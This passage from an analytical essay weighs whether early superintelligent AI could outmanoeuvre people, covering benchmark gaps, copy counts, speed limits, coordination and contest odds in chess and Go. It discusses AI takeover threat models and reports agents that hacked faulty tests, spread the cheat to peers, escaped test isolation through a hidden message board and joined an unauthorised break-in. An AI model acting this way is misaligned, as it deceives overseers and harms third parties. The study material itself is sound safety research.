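Mollick was one enthusiastic user testing a model on tasks he chose, so his account can't show how often the model fails. But the remaining weakness he describes is the same one found in Epoch AI's test. The models do well when somebody has specified what a good result looks like, but much less well when they have to decide that themselves.

### New puzzles, long tasks and the physical world

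A year earlier, unfamiliar puzzles were the standard example of something easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, was solved by at least two people without training. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models scored under 5 percent when the test appeared in 2025, while people succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 attempts, typically in about two minutes. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, then plan how to reach that goal. Early scores were close to zero, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

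The leaderboard looked very different by mid-November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The best models have closed the gap, and the Policy Lab's forecast that they would not match experts at abstract puzzles until spring 2027 already looks too slow. Some other models were almost as good as the leaders at the oldest puzzles but failed almost completely at the games, so whether AI is uneven in this respect now depends on the model.

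The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets it keep notes as it plays. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 99.9 percent and cost less to run with another harness that also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 96.7 percent with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". In July, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past the first level of one game under the official rules but solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its long history of moves. Differences in harness may also account for some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

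The higher scores are probably the better measure of what the models can do, since a person who had to rely on written notes after every move, rather than remembering their thoughts, would play badly too. But the episode also shows that it is risky to rely on a model's weakness. Astra appeared to have a large gap in handling unfamiliar situations, and a change of settings removed most of it without any new training. Morris and colleagues recommend measuring jaggedness in whole systems, including their tools, as well as in models alone.

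Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models get better with practice, which is different from remembering what happened a few moves ago. Models play the same complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly to see whether they learn from their mistakes. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they did. This fits the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing long-term memories, and it is one of the few weaknesses from 2025 that more recent tests have confirmed.

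AI agents can now complete longer tasks, but their reliability is still in doubt. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures tasks by how long they take human experts and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reports that these estimates had passed 16 hours by November 2026, though METR considers estimates above 16 hours highly uncertain. Success half the time is a low standard for unsupervised work. An analysis of METR's 2025 data, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that an agent could succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long. If that ratio still holds, an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about four hours.

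Whether AI outperforms people can also depend on how much time both have. Margondai and colleagues describe an older test of AI research skills in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. In 2025, every model tested on Vending-Bench, a simulation of a small business, sometimes fell into a loop of errors and never recovered. More recent models do better in at least some long games. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty within six months.

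Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Such a plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of business students, and it is good evidence that the model could plan a business. He ended the trial before the business opened because he was worried that customers would get poor value for their money, so the trial provides no evidence that the model could run a business for a year.

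Using a computer is a less obvious weakness than it was in 2025, when models failed because they kept clicking in the wrong place. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of tasks in ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken about 75 minutes.

The widest gap is in the physical world. Robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that Margondai and colleagues cite. A robot can fail because of poor hands as well as poor judgement, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the best language models reason. It better supports the conclusion that an AI system in 2026 would still need people to do its physical work.

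### Whether the gaps are closing

Many specific gaps have closed, often quickly. Margondai and colleagues found that where AI overtook experts on a test, it usually went from well below their level to at or above it within one or two years. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading models' scores rose from less than 1 percent to 100 percent even faster.

Other weaknesses have changed in kind. Mollick writes that those of the newest models are no longer simple errors and invented facts, and are harder to describe. The Decoder's account of AA-Briefcase shows the same pattern within a single test. Weaker models overlook files or produce unusable documents, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that become clear only when someone combines several sources. These subtler errors do less harm to most users but are harder for a supervisor to spot.

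The way researchers build tests makes the gaps look more permanent than they are. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from its set of test tasks because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always show AI falling short. ARC Prize likewise designs new puzzles to be hard for AI and easy for people, so low first scores are partly a result of that design.

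Developers' attention to well-known tests creates a bias in the opposite direction. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, extended GDPval, a public test of professional work in 44 occupations. Five leading models scored between 79 and 86 percent on the original and between 58 and 65 percent on the extended version. Fable 5 scored lowest on the original and highest on the extension. Mercor benefits if customers distrust public tests, and its additional tasks may simply be harder. But harder tasks alone would not obviously move Fable 5 from last to first, so the gap on public tests may appear to be closing partly because developers prepare their models for those tests.

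In their experiment on scientific ideas, Mathur and colleagues found that stronger models produced more ideas on average, but their results also varied more between questions, with long lists for some and few ideas for others. This is limited evidence of growing unevenness, because the number of ideas can't fall below zero and has no upper limit, so a higher average leaves room for a wider spread.

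The results in mathematics are a better reason to think that unevenness is growing in one sense. Models went from competition questions to the Riemann hypothesis, while their judgement about a chart or a research plan improved much less. No existing test measures these changes on one scale, but the gap between AI's best and worst abilities has probably widened, even as fewer abilities remain below the human level. For people who hope to outmanoeuvre an early superintelligence, the shrinking number of weaknesses matters more than the widening gap.

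### Predicting the profile of a stronger system

By most definitions, a superintelligence could not have the same gaps as today's models, but its skills might rank in the same order from strongest to weakest. If models in 2026 are worst at judging their own work, that could be the skill in which the first superintelligence has its smallest lead over humans, or one of the few in which it has none.

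The 2025 profiles allow a rough check on this kind of forecast. A prediction then that the best models would remain poor at learning from experience and at open-ended judgement would have been largely right a year later, but the same prediction about unfamiliar puzzles, which many researchers regarded as a more basic weakness, would have been badly wrong. A handful of cases over one year can't establish a rule, but they suggest that gaps last longer when the work is hard to score, as Toner argued, and that even a gap that looks fundamental can disappear.

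It isn't clear what the models learned in order to master ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, said that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying every possible action. But it may have become good at small puzzle games without becoming equally good at handling other unfamiliar situations. If it did learn to handle novelty in general, there would be much less reason for Sutskever's worry about poor generalisation, and improvements in other fields should follow soon.

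The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that researchers have adequate ways of measuring machine cognition. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes her view that AI is an "alien intelligence", which researchers should study with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. It mentions a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse had learned to respond to its questioners' unconscious movements, so its record of correct answers did not predict how it would do when it could not see them. Similarly, a model's score is a poor basis for predicting a very different system if researchers don't know how the model gets that score.

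A related weakness in the statistics is that the Policy Lab's model assumes a strong skill can make up for a weak one on any given test. The researchers also tried a version in which a test requires all of its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. That version is closer to the case of a system whose plan fails if any step fails. Forecasts of when AI will surpass experts on each skill therefore don't directly show when it could carry out a complicated plan.

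Public scores may also lag behind the strongest models, since the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was internal to OpenAI. Anyone planning to rely on a weakness would have to test for it in the system they faced, with the memory and tools it would have at the time, and consider whether the system was trying to do well on the test.

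## Whether speed and numbers can replace deeper thinking

An AI system might be superintelligent without ever having an idea beyond the reach of an able person, if it ran fast enough or in enough copies. Bostrom's speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence both work this way. They are also the easiest forms to imagine, because they require only more of a kind of mind that already exists. How powerful they would be depends partly on the available computing power and partly on how much of the world's work gets easier with more or faster thinkers.

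### What software adds to an ordinary mind

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds. |
| Faster thinking | More computing power can speed up one chain of reasoning or run many side by side. |
| Larger working memory | A system can keep far more material in mind at once than a person can. |
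| Independence from any one machine | A system can move to a better computer or spread across several. |
| Exact copying | A copy starts with everything the original has learned, and its operator can pause, store and restart it. |
| Shared learning | Copies can pass on raw experience, or even the adjustments that training makes to their internal settings. |

The ability to copy AI systems may matter most, because skilled people are slow to train. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company with artificial researchers could multiply their number by 20 within hours by running them on computers taken from other work. Shared learning is less certain to help, since a record of what another agent did may not be enough to teach a system how to act.

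Larger working memory is a somewhat different kind of advantage from speed and copying. A mind that reasons like a person but can hold a million lines of code in working memory might solve problems too large for anyone to grasp as a whole. "Human-level" AI with these advantages would therefore already have a little of what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues also consider what would happen if individual systems stopped improving near the human level. One possible reason is the "abstraction barrier", their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw data. Even then, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence. Such a collective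 might also be easier to run than a human organisation, because an AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, while a human one needs layers of managers.

The strength of the argument depends on what "human-level" means. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the ability of the median person, and a million people of median mathematical ability might never prove what one good mathematician can. But a developer would presumably copy its best system. If that system were as good as a leading scientist, the copies would outnumber all the leading scientists in history.

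### How many copies a developer could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposed that AI systems with roughly human abilities were cooperating to overthrow humanity, and set aside why they might want to. He argued that they would not need superhuman insight, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

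The estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁶, seconds, which is about 300 million years. With the same computation, the developer could run 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky put this at more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more efficiently.

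Figures for OpenAI allow a rough check. The company had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, after quadrupling it in each of the previous two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An earlier Epoch AI article, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, estimated that 480,000 such chips do about 10²⁵ useful operations a day. At that rate, OpenAI's fleet could have run about 4 million copies of Karnofsky's hypothetical AI. If the fleet's computing power kept quadrupling each year, it could run about 270 million copies by the end of 2028, well before 2036, even without any gain in software efficiency.

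The answer also depends on what counts as one worker. In the earlier article, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word) a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by this measure GPT-5's output matched the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a plausible range of 400,000 to about 300 million. It stressed that these workers could do only the tasks AI could already do.

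Forecasts for the next few years are higher. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years' production of AI hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion with cheap models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario, projected that one leading company would be running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its computing power.

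In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how quickly a population of AI copies could grow. They observe that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens in under three years, and they put the general fall in cost at about tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At those combined rates, a developer with a million copies one year could have 25 million equally capable copies the next. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.

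The first of these factors partly overlaps with the second, because better chips and better software both lower prices. More recent figures avoid this overlap. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports the growth in the capacity of the world's chips to run agents. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring a further threefold gain each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 14-fold a year, which is slower than 25-fold but still means nearly 200 times as many copies after two years.

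These totals are the number of copies the hardware could support, and not all of those copies would be free to work on a single project. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, so a developer that wanted 100 million researchers would have to take computers from paying customers. A hostile system would have to do the same without being noticed, or find computers elsewhere. Karnofsky thought keeping human-level AI scarce would not remove the danger, since an escaped system could run copies of itself on any spare computers it managed to rent or break into.

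His estimate of the number of copies has held up well. He also assumed that each copy could do whatever a remote worker can, which is less clear, since no current model met Epoch AI's standard on any of its staff's tasks. Finally, he assumed that the copies would work together effectively, which is harder than it sounds.

### What limits speed

A human-level AI would not necessarily be fast. In *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, an online discussion, one participant objected that people who imagine human-level AI often picture something that thinks as fast as a computer does arithmetic, which would already be a superintelligence. Early human-level systems might run fifty times slower than people. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 make this a reasonable worry. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users will accept, GPT-5 would need between 48 minutes and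 8 hours to do programming that takes a person an hour. But agents can be much faster on suitable work. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks.

Even a very fast mind has to wait for the rest of the world. Suppose that thinking makes up a share p of a project and that the system thinks s times faster than people do. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the whole project runs faster by a factor of:

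1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking is 10 times faster | Thinking is 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a ten-year project is 80 percent thinking and 20 percent waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people, a mind that thinks 100 times faster would finish it in just over two years, nearly all of that time spent waiting. If the project were 99 percent thinking, it would take about ten weeks. Once thinking is fast enough, reducing the waiting saves far more time than speeding up the thinking further.

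A fast mind can avoid some of the waiting. It might replace an experiment with a calculation, choose its experiments better or run them all at once, and each of these raises p. The formula is therefore fair for a fixed plan but too pessimistic for a system that can choose among plans. The possible savings vary by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in drug development and high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. A hostile system would have good reason to choose hacking over inventing a new weapon, because hacking is almost all thinking and typing.

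People would also have less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Speed can therefore help more against human opponents than in a laboratory, because the opponents' decisions don't speed up.

### What limits numbers

Amdahl's law also applies to adding workers, with p as the share of the work that can be divided among them and s as the number of workers. If 90 percent of a job can be divided, a thousand workers finish it about ten times as fast as one worker, and a million workers are barely faster than a thousand. This calculation overstates the speedup because it assumes the workers lose no time explaining things to one another.

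*Organizing Intelligence*, the model of firms by Imas and colleagues, includes this cost. Greater competence at the tasks themselves raises output per worker in a firm of any size, while coordination determines how large the firm can grow before output per worker starts to fall. In their illustrative example, where c is the workers' average score for coordination, the best size is:

best number of workers = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

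Ordinary specialists have a c of 0.75, so their best team size is 6. A c of 0.97 gives 57, and 0.999 gives about 1,750. Once c is above 1, there is no best size, and every additional worker makes the others more productive. The number 1.75 is an arbitrary choice, so the exact sizes mean little, but the formula shows how AI could beat every human at the tasks themselves and still work best in small groups. If it coordinated only as well as the average person in the example, its best team would be about seven copies.

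A low score for coordination doesn't limit the total number of copies. Two firms of six coders produce slightly more than one firm of twelve, so a developer with 300 million copies could organise them into 50 million teams of six. Each team could test a different drug candidate or search a different program for flaws. The teams would be much less useful for a single plan whose parts all affect one another, and taking over the world might well be such a plan.

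Copies of one model have some obvious advantages when they work together. They think alike, and they can hand over unfinished work in full instead of summarising it. So far, though, these advantages haven't been enough. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or didn't check their work properly. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to single agents working for a long time.

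The largest measurements show steady but shrinking gains. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to recreate complex programs and counted how many of the original programs' tests their versions passed.

| Agents | Average over five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

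On pandoc, each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. The extra agents helped, but a thousand of them did not do nearly a thousand times as well as one.

Simple probability explains part of this pattern. Suppose that eleven identical agents each make one attempt at a problem, without communicating. Each is equally likely to produce the best attempt, so any ten of them will beat the remaining one 10 times out of 11. A hundred agents have the same advantage over ten, and a thousand over a hundred. Each further improvement of the same size therefore requires ten times as many agents as the one before. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested whether four agent systems could beat this rate by building on their earlier attempts. With a large enough budget, their gains slowed to this rate or below it.

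Adding agents helps more when they are well organised. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working separately achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 did. Agents in teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra one raised the teams' scores about twice as much as it raised those of separate agents. With 100 agents, medium-sized teams did better than either separate agents or one large team, much as the model of firms would predict.

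That experiment also provides the best direct evidence that numbers can make up for ability. It used teams of ten copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, and enough of these teams overtook GPT-5.6 Sol agents that cost the same. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the researchers priced it by computer time and GPT-5.6 Sol by what OpenAI charges customers, but it still shows that a large group of weaker agents can beat a smaller group of stronger ones on some tasks.

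Much larger groups exist, but they are harder to learn from. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a group of about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group attempted, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. They never tried a single agent, so nobody knows how much the additional agents contributed. *Avalon-M1* also notes a finding that coordination helps less as individual agents improve.

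### Copies that make the same mistakes

Large groups of people often judge well because their errors differ and partly cancel out, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, averaging the judgements of N copies is only as good as averaging those of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) independent judges. This number never exceeds 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million copies is no better than averaging ten independent judges.

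The limit affects judgement much more than search. If a million copies look for a flaw in a program, only one has to find it, and a quick test shows whether the flaw is real. If they have to decide whether a government is bluffing, they can't check their answer and may all make the same mistake. A developer could vary the copies' instructions and experience, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the benefit of real diversity this would provide.

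Agents that read one another's work can also pick up errors they would not have made alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected, which its instructions forbade.

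Only 7 percent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Agents that saw a cheat rejected learned that cheating was not acceptable, but they also learned how to do it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

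Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12 percent.

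The study is strong evidence that agents in a group do not fail independently, and that testing one alone can miss how it behaves with others. This is a weakness for anyone who runs a large collective, which could include a hostile AI, because thousands of agents might copy a trick that passes a check without doing the job. It is also a danger to people, because one agent's bad behaviour could spread to others that would have behaved well.

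Vaid's study doesn't show that large collectives inevitably become corrupt. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest code could pass, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Copying a neighbour's trick also doesn't require the long-term cooperation that Karnofsky's argument needs.

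Imas and colleagues describe an incident that comes closer to that. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were taking cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from one another. They found a shared store of software packages, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on false beliefs about how their work would be graded. About 700 of the agents then joined in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated well enough to do real damage despite being wrong about why they were doing it, so a collective can be dangerous without being wise or even understanding its own situation.

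### Vinge's dog again

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would ever arrive at a human insight. If human minds have a similar limit, some problems would require deeper thinking than any number of fast human-level systems could provide, though it is hard to say which problems these are.

Some hard problems don't show a limit specific to speed and numbers, because deeper thinking wouldn't solve them either. No mind can work out the result of an experiment if existing evidence doesn't determine it. Other problems have too many possibilities to search. If each new item in a puzzle doubles the number of combinations, a system that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Even a cleverer mind would need a shortcut, which a fast one might also find.

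Speed and numbers may be less able to solve problems that require a new concept. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism. Humans got from Newton to Einstein in little more than two centuries by inventing those concepts one at a time and testing them against the world, so ordinary human thinking was enough, given time and experiments. The thought experiment raises doubts about whether today's models can invent concepts in this way. If they can't, running them faster wouldn't give them that ability.

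Numbers can replace depth only if each attempt has some chance of producing the right idea. If a mind has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting on an idea, a billion independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing it. If the chance is zero, as it presumably is for the dog, more attempts change nothing. After a million failures, nobody could tell whether the idea was rare or impossible. The collective also has to recognise the idea when it appears. A computer can check a proof, but a brilliant strategy might look no different from thousands of bad ones to the minds that produced it. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, who discussed suggestions from four strong players and voted on each move. Voting is a crude way to organise a team, but the game illustrates how hard it can be to turn many moderately good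 opinions into one excellent decision.

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle whether AI has begun to think more deeply than people. Ten thousand agents that each thought ten times as fast as a mathematician would do 100,000 years of human thinking in one year, probably more than people have devoted to most famous problems. They might solve a century-old problem simply by trying more ideas than mathematicians had.

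People may be unable to name the problems that lie beyond them, just as a dog could not ask the questions that relativity answers. But a struggle for control would involve many kinds of problems that people have solved with ordinary thinking, such as breaking into computers, raising money and designing weapons. A large and fast enough collective of human-level systems could probably solve them too, provided that it could get the materials, wait for experiments to finish and keep its members working on the same plan.

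## How much an edge in ability is worth in a contest

A system that could solve every problem involved in a takeover would still have to beat people trying to stop it, who would begin with nearly all the money, weapons and computers. How much more capable than them it would need to be depends on the contest. In some contests the slightly better player almost always wins, while in others the best possible player would do little better than a good one. Board games are the easiest place to start, because players have long kept precise records of their strength.

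### From rating points to chances of winning

Chess players use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is ahead by d points, that player's expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.56, or 0.64. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The table shows what such leads are worth in longer contests, assuming no draws.

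| Lead in points | Expected score in one game | Chance of winning most of 21 games | Chance of winning five games in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.76 | over 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.91 | over 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 800 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

A lead of 100 points is nearly decisive in a long match, but it helps little when a player has to win every game. A takeover may be more like having to win every game. The system might have to get past its developers' security, gather resources unnoticed and then survive the response, and failing at any of these could end the attempt.

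The advantage is reversed if people have to win every time, and being able to survive a loss may matter more than being stronger. A system 100 points weaker than its opponents has a 0.36 chance of winning each game. If it can lose without consequences, its chance of winning at least one of five games is 1 − 0.64⁵, or 0.89.

### Chess with pieces missing

Handicap matches in chess show how much of a lead in ability a handicap can cancel. A separate project has adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any person, to start without some of its pieces. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches between these versions and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers slower games, in which each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.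 *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), a forum discussion, gives the score late in another slow match. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman, who helps to run these versions, offered to the first strong player to beat one that gave up its queen in return for a knight.

| Leela's missing piece | Pace | Opponent | Result |
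|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
| Knight | Slow | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Slow | 17 strong players | Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| Queen | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Nakamura | The match was a draw |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Blitz | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Xiong won 20–14 |

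Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 of these games at the slightly slower speed Xiong used, and he was the only one who finished ahead. Even he had a losing record on his first day, and he said that practice against another version of Leela had helped. People can learn to beat a particular stronger opponent if they survive enough losses to it.

Time to think mattered almost as much as pieces. Playing slow games without a rook in Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31 against players with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points, so Leela played like someone rated 2321. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, also without a rook, it had played like someone rated 2909. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that slow games improve people's play by about 600 points. On that estimate, a person who would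 score half the points against Leela in a slow match would score about 3 percent in a blitz match. A machine could therefore gain a large advantage by forcing people to decide quickly, even if it became no more intelligent.

The project also estimates which players would be an even match for Leela in slow games. Leela is about level with a strong grandmaster rated 2600 when it plays without a knight, and with an international master rated 2400 when it plays without a rook. Even without the rook, it would be about 400 points ahead of a player rated 2000, with an expected score of 0.91.

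These results are impressive, but the handicaps are smaller than they sound. By the usual count, a knight is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and a full set of pieces, not counting the king, is worth 39. A person who receives a rook has 39 points of material against 34, only 15 percent more. Even receiving a queen gives the person only 30 percent more. With a large enough handicap, skill is not enough, and a player with only a king would lose to a beginner. An AI that began with stolen access to a few thousand computers would be much further behind humanity than a player without a queen is behind their opponent.

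Leela avoids even exchanges of pieces because, as Kaufman explains, being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in handicap games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side that starts behind often has to accept an even worse position to create chances. The players who beat Leela in Jerusalem simplified the game until their extra rook decided it. This took great care, since every winner's accuracy was at least 97 percent by a computer's measure, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

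Playing well from behind is a skill of its own. Kaufman reports that these versions are much better at it than ordinary chess programs, at least against opponents that play like people. An AI attempting a takeover could practice parts of the work, such as breaking into computers, but not the whole contest against the real world.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Go provides the best evidence that a system can be far better than humans on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, but it could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. Its training took less than 14 percent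 of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, the adversary was trained further and learned a better one, in which it lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

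The adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo beat professionals, but the adversary was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat. The players therefore could not be ranked in a single order of strength.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

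KataGo's developer then added examples of the trick to its training, and the repaired program stopped losing to the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this repair and two others would work against new attackers. In each case below, the repaired program examined about 65,536 positions before each move.

| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
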